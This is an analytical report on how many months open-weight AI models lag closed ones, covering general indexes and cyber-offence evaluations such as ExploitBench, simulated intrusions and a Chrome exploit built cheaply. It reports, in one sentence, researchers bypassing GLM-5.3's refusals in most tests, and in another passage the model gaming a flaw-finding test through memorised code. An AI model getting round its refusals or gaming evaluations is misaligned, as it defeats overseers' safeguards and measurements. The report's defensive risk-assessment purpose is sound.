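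The strongest open-weight models have meanwhile become even harder to run on home computers. Epoch counted models of up to about 40 billion parameters as small enough for the RTX 5090, and GLM-5.3 has 743 billion. At one byte per parameter, the format in which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 needs about 743 gigabytes of memory. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so a user would need at least 24 cards to hold the model.

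Z.ai also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it has 320 billion parameters, which would still fill ten cards, but it is cheap to use through a host. Kumari reports that Anthropic gave the model public information about two known flaws, and it combined them into a working Chrome exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. In *a year to fix security*, from September 2026, the developer who writes the blog jyn.dev treated the release of this model as the point of arrival. The developer argued that cheap models capable of dangerous hacking were now available to anyone, so programmes that give defenders early access to closed models were running out of time.

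### The arrival dates of Claude Opus 4.6

People who publish lags or warnings rarely state which definition of arrival they use, and the choice can move the date by months. In June, for example, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026, on AISI's short cyber tasks and CAISI's combined cyber score. But it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 in AISI's simulated intrusion. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model, in CAISI's assessment of overall ability, and was significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a private software engineering test.

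Using a general index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Adding four months to February also gives June, though this is a projection rather than a measured match.

| What counts as arrival | Date for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model matches it on cyber tests (AISI's short tasks, CAISI's combined score) | 16 June 2026 |
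| The average lag on a general index has passed (Epoch AI) | June 2026, projected |
| An open-weight model gets as far in a simulated intrusion (AISI) | After 16 June 2026 |
| An open-weight model matches its overall ability (CAISI) | After 16 June 2026 |
| A cheap model without effective safeguards is available (jyn.dev) | September 2026, if GLM-5.3 Flash is as capable |
| A matching model runs on one gaming card (Epoch AI) | August 2026 to February 2027, projected from the 2025 estimate |

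A bank that expects professional criminals should plan for 16 June at the latest. They can rent servers and build their own tools, so they may have reached the same ability with an earlier open-weight model. A small business that worries mainly about amateurs should not count on having until the end of the year or longer, because a professional group with a working copy can sell access to people who can't run the model themselves.

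## How the overall lag is measured

The projection for Claude Opus 4.6 used Epoch AI's average lag of four months. CAISI's estimate from the same spring is eight months. The two organisations use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

### Lag and score gap

Let F(t) be the highest score that any closed model has reached by date t, and G(t) the highest score of any open-weight model by that date. Then:

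score gap on date t = F(t) − G(t)

lag on date t = t − s, where s is the date on which a closed model first scored higher than G(t)

Suppose closed models gain one point a month and open-weight models follow five months behind, so the gap in scores is five points. If a company then releases a closed model that scores six points above the previous best, the gap widens to 11 points in a day. The lag is still five months, because the best open-weight model still matches the best closed model from five months ago. If instead nobody releases anything better for three months, the gap stays at five points and the lag grows to eight months.

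A sudden jump like this happened in December 2024, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. Epoch AI found that o1 scored 20 percentage points higher than Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, on the science test GPQA Diamond, and 29 points higher on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. A month later DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 only 130 days behind closed models.

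Score gaps are also hard to compare over time, because each index has its own scale and its makers revise it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that at the start of September 2026 the best open-weight model trailed the closed leader by three points on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave a gap of 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis had changed the index's tests in between, so these figures do not show that the gap grew fourfold.

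Raschka avoids this problem by using the company's separate Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. He counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score or higher to when the weights of an open model with that score became public. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December no better open-weight model had come out, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

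The lag therefore grows by a day every day and drops when a better open-weight model appears. It is lowest when measured on a release day and highest when measured just before the next release. The choice of release date also matters a little. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and counting from the announcement would cut the lag by 12 days. But until November people could use the model only through Moonshot.

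### Epoch AI's average

Epoch AI estimates the average lag at four months using its Capabilities Index, on which the original GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. The estimate covers January to May 2026, when the gap between closed and open-weight models averaged eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

Comparing two models shows roughly how such a figure is calculated. Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level 153 days (about five months) earlier, on 18 November 2025, with a score of 153.45.

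Epoch's average is lower partly because Epoch allows for uncertainty in the scores. It repeatedly draws benchmark results at random from its data, recalculates the index each time, and counts how often the open-weight model beats each earlier closed model. If the open-weight model wins in at least 5% of the draws, Epoch treats it as having caught up. The ranges for Kimi K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) and Gemini 3 Pro (150.8 to 161.4) overlap so much that Kimi K2.6 may well pass this test. Epoch would then count from a later closed model, and the lag on that day would be shorter than five months. Epoch says its average would rise to six months if it required the open-weight model to have the higher score.

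A strict rule can produce odd results when scores are close. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94 points, against 150.00 for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Under the strict rule, GLM-5.1 was therefore eight months behind. With a tenth of a point more, it would have beaten GPT-5, and its lag could have fallen below five months. The 5% rule reduces the effect of such small differences, but it also counts some models as level that are probably a little worse.

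Epoch makes this comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averages the results. The lag between a single pair of models can differ from this average because it may be measured on a release day, when the lag is short, and because it ignores how long the open model remained the best one available. Based on the published scores, Kimi K2.6's lag grew from 153 days at release to 191 days at the end of Epoch's period.

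The average gap of eight points seems to imply a lag longer than four months. Epoch compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The two measures differ partly because Epoch applies the 5% rule when it counts months but not when it counts points.

### Epoch's earlier estimate

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported a headline lag of three months for the period since January 2023. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. Epoch describes the 2026 lag as slightly larger, but it computed the two averages differently. In 2025 it averaged over scores, measuring the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each level on the index. In 2026 it averaged over days.

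The two calculations can give very different answers. Suppose open-weight and closed models are level at 90 points at the end of December. Closed models reach 100 points on 1 January and 110 on 1 July. Open-weight models reach 100 on 1 April and 110 on 1 November. They reach the first score three months after closed models and the second four months after, so the average over scores is 3.5 months. The average over days from 1 January to 1 November is 1.25 months, because the lag climbs from zero to three months by April, drops back to zero, stays there until July, and then climbs to four months by November.

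Averaging over days tends to give the lower figure when progress comes in steps, so the new method probably does not explain why Epoch's estimate went up. The increase might be due to chance, since four months is well inside the interval for 2025.

The average over scores is more useful for anyone who treats the lag as warning time, because it measures how long a new level of ability is available only in closed models. But it leaves out levels that no open-weight model has reached yet, and some of those may take longer to match than earlier ones did.

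Epoch gives two reasons its 2026 estimate may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and Epoch can score only models with enough public results, while the leading companies do not always release their strongest models. Missing scores can also make the estimate too long. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model released in April, had no index score in Epoch's May 2026 data. If it was better than Kimi K2.6, the true lag was shorter than the estimate.

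### CAISI's method

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, a week after the model came out. CAISI uses a method from the design of school and psychological tests, called item response theory. It treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question, then estimates how able the students are and how hard the questions are from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The probability that model i solves task j is:

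p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. If θ is larger than δ by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is smaller by 1, about 27%. Unlike averaging percentages, this method treats solving a hard task as stronger evidence of ability than solving an easy one, and it can put models that took somewhat different tests on one scale. CAISI fitted the formula to 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a field.

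CAISI then converts θ into points similar to chess ratings. On this scale GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, each with a margin of 28. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The 460 points between the two models therefore correspond to:

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

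So the odds that GPT-5.5 solves a given task are about 14 times the odds for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a range of roughly 11 to 18 times if the errors in the two scores are independent. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance, and if V4 Pro has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 has about a 61% chance, so GPT-5.5 does not solve 14 times as many tasks.

The difference looks smaller in the benchmark totals, because every benchmark includes tasks that both models nearly always solve or nearly always fail. If V4 Pro had a 99% chance of solving each task in one third of a benchmark, 50% in another third and 1% in the rest, it would score 50% overall. With odds 14 times as good on every task, GPT-5.5 would score about 69%.

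To express the difference in months, CAISI compared V4 Pro with earlier American models. It found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own benchmark results made V4 Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

### Why CAISI and DeepSeek disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI's results for V4 Pro and the two closed models most relevant here were:

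| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
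| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on one of the two science tests. It fell far behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the two tests CAISI describes as held out and uncontaminated, meaning that developers should not have been able to train on their tasks. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-2 and calls the version CAISI used semi-private, because some outside companies may have seen the tasks.

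Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that users in a top-voted thread on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, called the evaluation a "hit piece" and objected to the choice of held-out benchmarks. Other users posted results that showed V4 Pro at the frontier on advanced academic problems, which fits CAISI's own mathematics scores. CAISI states in the evaluation that it committed to all its benchmarks in advance rather than picking them by their results. It also ran the model on servers it rented and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond to rule out set-up errors.

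CAISI fixed the tests beforehand, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well, but the set may still not be a fair sample of useful work. Because every field counts equally, two benchmarks, one for cybersecurity and one for abstract reasoning, make up two-fifths of the weight for V4 Pro, and CAISI estimated the cybersecurity score from a subset of the tasks. Outsiders cannot check PortBench, whose full description CAISI had promised for later. But a critic who rejects the held-out tests has to explain why V4 Pro does so much worse on tasks its developer has not seen.

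CAISI's trend lines compare the best publicly released American models with the best Chinese ones, which is slightly different from comparing closed models with open-weight ones. In spring 2026 the difference hardly mattered, because the highest-scoring open-weight models were Chinese, but a strong American open-weight release would not shorten the lag CAISI measures.

CAISI had seen a similar division in an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. Its evaluation gives no lag in months, but the scores imply very different lags in mathematics and software engineering. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on the SMT 2025 mathematics test, beating the 91.8% of GPT-5, which was then three months old. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 56.2%, compared with 66.7% for Opus 4, which was more than five months old.

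### Private and public benchmarks

A 2026 comparison of closed and open-weight models used 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. For most benchmarks, the analysts set score thresholds five percentage points apart and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. Open-weight models trailed by roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones.

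The most likely reason is that developers tune the models to particular benchmarks. Epoch gave this explanation for small models and considers it plausible for open-weight models in general. Some benchmark questions may also have been in the training data.

Part of the difference may come from the testing itself. People who run private benchmarks often send the tasks to outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data, and a badly configured host can make an open-weight model perform worse. Some private tests are also not fully private, and closed models may have had more chances to benefit from that. Both problems would make the lag look longer than it is. Bad hosting cannot explain CAISI's result, since CAISI ran V4 Pro itself.

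The remaining estimates also each cover one kind of task. On Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow furniture assembly in photographs, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months in September 2026, according to Epoch's summary. In October, Barry reported a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Epoch's four-month estimate and CAISI's eight-month estimate are closer than they first appear. Epoch's figure rises to six months under its strict rule, and its index relies on public results, on which open-weight models look better. The lag before an open-weight model handles unfamiliar work as well as a given closed model is likely to be nearer to CAISI's figure. Epoch's shorter figure is safer for planning when preparations have to be finished in time, since a few of the abilities that matter may resemble the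 public tests.

### Whether the lag has narrowed

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, as the first open-weight model to match it, after about 14 months. The lags of 2025 and 2026 are much shorter.

On at least some measures, most of the narrowing had already happened by the summer of 2024. The lag of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published that July, depends heavily on the measure. On Epoch's index, the model was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. On the Progress Index, it was 71 days behind. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, it had only just matched GPT-4, which put it more than a year behind.

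| Model or period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | About 14 months behind GPT-4 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 71 days | Raschka |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days | Raschka |
| Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months | Epoch AI |
| Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
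| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days | Raschka |

Only Raschka's rows are directly comparable with one another, and they show no steady decline in the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the shortest lag, but only a week shorter than Llama's in 2024. Amazon Ergo has the longest, but it was the best American open-weight model when it came out, not the best overall.

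Private benchmarks suggest that the gap has widened since early 2025. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and grew afterwards. One reason, according to WeirdML, is that R1 did not quite match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on its tasks, despite coming out four months later. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had caught up. The WeirdML analysis calls its conclusions tentative because they are based on few models.

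In September 2026 Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, made the strongest case that the lag is narrowing. As Tom's Hardware reports, Mozilla used data from the research organisation METR on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models complete with a 50% success rate. It estimated a lag of 4.4 months, close to Epoch's figure. It also calculated that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates the lag amounts to 0.8 of a doubling, and open-weight models would close it in about 11 months.

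There are good reasons to doubt that they will. A trend fitted to past releases may project the rapid catching up of 2024 into later years, and the other measures show little or no narrowing since then. Mozilla also advocates open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. The figure is for models on hosted services. In Mozilla's data, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server was 10 points below the top score on the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor was 23 points below.

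A single release can make the lag seem to have vanished even when other measures still show one. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's front-end coding tests. In Arena's broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Until then, officials had relied on estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. But by Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and AISI and CAISI found it significantly weaker than the leading closed models at cyber tasks.

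Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer still. According to Franzen, it scored above GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index before its weights were public, when Astra had been out for less than two months. By 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points on the Progress Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Fable 5.1 on that index in early November, so a defender who relied on Epoch's four-month average would have been about two months late in preparing for an open-weight model with Fable 5.1's general abilities.

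## How far open models trail in cyber capability

Kimi K3.1 Pro's place on a general index is a weak guide to how well it can hack. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was about three months behind closed models by Raschka's general measure. Yet in July 2026, Kimi K3 failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the leading closed models did so in about half. Cybersecurity therefore needs its own measurements of the lag, and testers have made more of them than for any other dangerous capability. The results are fairly easy to check because an exploit either works or fails, whereas measuring how much a model helps with pathogen work can require laboratory trials with volunteers. For open-weight models released between April and August 2026, most estimates of the lag in cyber capability are between four and seven months.

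### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) and GLM-5.2 (June 2026), that it thought might lead the field in cybersecurity when they came out. Each model attempted 70 short tasks, each task five times, using up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A token is a unit of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. The tasks include finding and exploiting flaws, working out what a program does without its source code, attacking websites and breaking encryption. Eighteen of them suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years of experience, and eight need more than ten.

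GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. The match is least certain at the expert level, which has only eight tasks. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months old. AISI used 70 tasks so that it could compare the new models with older ones. Both open-weight models still matched the same closed models when AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, 20 times the original limit.

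The Last Ones is AISI's simulated intrusion into a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with initial access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps. AISI ran each model ten times and stopped a run at 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out a little under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months old and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this test, and AISI's headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better.

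AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks, though the other networks gave broadly similar results. Closed models had also improved by July. GPT-5.6 Sol got furthest in The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times, but the extra runs would help little if the model stopped at the same obstacle every time.

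The simulated networks have no security staff or defensive software, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. This makes the intrusion easier for every model, so it affects the estimate of what they could do in a real company more than it affects the lag. It would distort the lag too if closed models were better at avoiding detection, which The Last Ones does not measure.

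### GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests

CAISI used two other benchmarks and also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the first, ExploitBench, from 41 real flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. A model earns credit for up to 16 stages of progress on each flaw, and the last stages amount to full control of the program. The second, CTF-Archive, is a set of 285 hard hacking puzzles from a platform developed by Arizona State University.

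| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

The closed models rank differently on the two benchmarks, so a lag based on either alone could mislead. On CTF-Archive, GLM-5.2 also scored somewhat below the 46% that CAISI had recorded for Opus 4.6 in May. CAISI found the two models level on its combined score, which uses the item response method and also includes two older cyber benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench.

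### Kimi K3 and the first complete intrusion

UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before it planned to release the weights. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark. The institutes did not explain the difference, which is smaller than K3's lead over either GLM-5.2 score.

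K3's 32% score came entirely from partial progress. It did not gain the ability to run its own code, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models gained it in 20 on average. For an attacker who needs a finished exploit, K3 would therefore be much further behind than its score suggests, although a skilled person could continue from where the model stopped.

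In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 also completed the whole intrusion in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already done this, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, but it shows that people would soon be able to download a model that can sometimes carry out such an attack without help. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

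The assessment was preliminary. Because of the way K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and their overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone. They did not give the lag in months. K3 was stronger than GLM-5.2, which had matched closed models from February, and weaker than the closed models of April. If Moonshot kept to its planned date of 27 July, this puts K3 roughly four to six months behind.

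Irregular found a similar mix of progress and failure when it ran K3 on its own servers. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of attacks with many dependent stages. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages but had never finished a challenge. K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber, where models have to find flaws in real targets. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is due less to missing security knowledge than to poor reliability on long tasks.

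At the end of 2025, every model that Irregular had publicly evaluated scored zero on CyScenarioBench. Closed models began to solve challenges in early 2026, and Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* dates K3's first success to August. Irregular traces the closed models' progress to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. K3 is seven to eight months behind, counting from that release to the end of July.

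### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 at the end of August, after two weeks of extra safety testing. CAISI, a US institute, assessed it on 17 September. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems.

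Twelve days later, Anthropic's researchers reached a similar conclusion in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), writing that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had now arrived. In their ExploitBench tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Mythos Preview dates from April, so the lag on this measure is between four and five months. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it had justified its limited release of Mythos Preview by predicting that other models would soon catch up, but CAISI's estimate makes the result more credible. Fasano and colleagues also used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

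GLM-5.3 did less well on long attacks. In October it completed three of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In separate tests, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12, according to Realtid. The scenario sets differed, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain.

Some of GLM-5.3's success at finding flaws may also have come from memory. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, though sometimes the memorized code only confirmed what the model had already found. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memory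 inflates the scores of both open-weight and closed models. It would make the lag look too short only if open-weight models relied on memory more than closed models do.

Epoch AI's estimate is longer. On the cybersecurity version of its Capabilities Index, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in October 2026, and Barry found that it scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. How well this fits with other evidence depends on the date from which the months are counted. If the months are counted back from mid-October, they give a date between mid-March and mid-April, close to the release of Mythos Preview, and the estimate would nearly agree with Anthropic's. If the months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release, they give late January to late February, which would put the model at about the level GLM-5.2 had already reached in AISI's tests. That would be hard to reconcile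 with GLM-5.3's lead over GLM-5.2 elsewhere.

### Why the estimates differ

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a model gets past each step of an intrusion with probability q, and a run ends at its first failure. The probability of completing all 32 steps of The Last Ones is then:

q³²

If a run takes 32 steps, a model that passes each step 98% of the time would finish about 52% of its runs, and one that passes 96% of the time would finish about 27%. AISI's short tasks could easily miss a two-point difference, because 70 tasks with five attempts each give only 350 results per model. This may be why GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only Opus 4.5 in the network.

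K3 completed one run in ten, which by the same formula implies a success rate of about 93% per step. The best closed model completed seven in ten, which implies about 99%. At those rates, K3 would get through about 12 steps on average and the best closed model about 27. K3 actually averaged 17, and the leading closed models together averaged 28.5, so the formula is crude. Steps vary in difficulty, and a model can stall at one of them however reliable it is elsewhere.

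Token limits can also change the measured lag. AISI found that GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. Stopping the runs at that point would have shown no lag, but at 100 million tokens the lag was nearly seven months. Longer runs give models more time to recover from mistakes, and the stronger closed models made better use of that time.

The limits themselves are hard to compare because testers count tokens differently. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens for each CTF-Archive puzzle. It counted everything the model wrote in full, new text it read at 23%, and all the text it read, including repeats, at a further 2%. A model that writes 300,000 tokens, reads one million new ones and rereads its notes until its total reading reaches 20 million has used:

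300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens

A run within CAISI's limit of one million can involve more than 20 million tokens in total. If AISI counts every token equally, its limit of 2.5 million for short tasks is stricter than CAISI's, even though its number is larger.

Elicitation explains some of the disagreement between testers who use the same benchmark. In the joint assessment, the leading closed models took full control in 20 of 41 ExploitBench tasks, or 49%. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built complete exploits in only 14% of attempts, although it had the highest ExploitBench score in CAISI's July report. The testers probably used different tools, budgets and definitions of success, so their percentages should not be compared directly. A lag estimate is more reliable when one organisation ran both models in the same way, as AISI, CAISI and Anthropic each did, though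 the set-up may still suit one model better.

The choice of which closed model to compare against matters most when closed models improve in jumps. An open-weight model that falls between the closed models released in February and April, as K3 did, can count as four or six months behind, depending on which one the tester considers closer. CAISI and Epoch reduce this problem by combining several benchmarks into one score, but the result then depends on which benchmarks they include.

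*How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks overstate the general ability of open-weight models, and they probably overstate their cyber capability too. ExploitBench is public, and the vulnerabilities it uses were known before the models were trained or tested, so the lag may be longer than the four to five months that Anthropic's comparison implies.

### Whether the lag narrowed

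| Open-weight model | Test | Lag | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of January to September 2025 | Internal cyber tests | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Short tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | The Last Ones | More than 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months | AISI |
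| Kimi K3, July 2026 | First solved CyScenarioBench scenario | 7 to 8 months, counted from GPT-5.2 | Irregular |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | CAISI's cyber assessment | About 4 months | CAISI, as reported by The Straits Times |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | ExploitBench | 4 to 5 months, counted from Mythos Preview | Fasano and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The lag on short tasks very probably narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. AISI, the only tester in the table with figures for both periods, found a lag of four or five months, down from six to ten. Its evidence of narrowing on whole intrusions is weaker, because GLM-5.2's lag of seven months is within the 2025 range and V4-Pro did worse.

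Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 widened the score gap in April. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models of February but scored 36 points below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. CAISI's 2025 evaluation had also found a large gap, with DeepSeek V3.1 scoring 40% on Cybench and GPT-5 scoring 74%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

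In building exploits, open-weight models caught up with the April jump about as quickly as they had with earlier, smaller advances, although that jump had seemed the most likely to lengthen the lag. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview in under five months. For long attacks, the lag may have stayed at around seven months or grown. K3 was the first open-weight model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in one of ten runs, and GLM-5.3 completed fewer than a quarter of Irregular's scenarios.

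A model can be well behind the frontier and still be able to break a particular target, so the longer lag estimates should not reassure defenders too much. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's index when it built the attacks on six Firefox releases that Lee describes in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026). Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

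Irregular's and Epoch's October results are for a model from August. Moonshot has since published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but no one can say whether it shortened the lag until its cyber capability has been evaluated.

Closed models made another jump with GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's general index in November, scoring above the trend from before Astra. Counting from Astra's release, the earliest projected date for an open-weight model to match its cyber abilities is January 2027. If one does so sooner, the lag will be shorter than any in the table. If none has by early April, the lag will exceed seven months, the upper end of AISI's range for 2026.

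## What makes the lag longer or shorter

Some causes lengthen the lag and others shorten it, and together they determine whether an open-weight model matches GPT-6 Astra in January 2027 or only after April. Open-weight developers have much less computing power than the leading closed developers, which lengthens the lag. They narrow the gap because each level of ability gets cheaper to reach and because they can copy the leaders' methods and outputs. The lag can also change suddenly if a company near the frontier starts or stops publishing its weights.

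### Computing power

Epoch AI has estimated how many arithmetic operations developers used to train some of the models on its Capabilities Index. The table gives the estimates in units of 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) operations.

| Model | Release | Weights | Training operations (10²⁴) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 21 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 33 | 142 |
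| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | Open | 4.0 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 500 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 66 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 | 146 |
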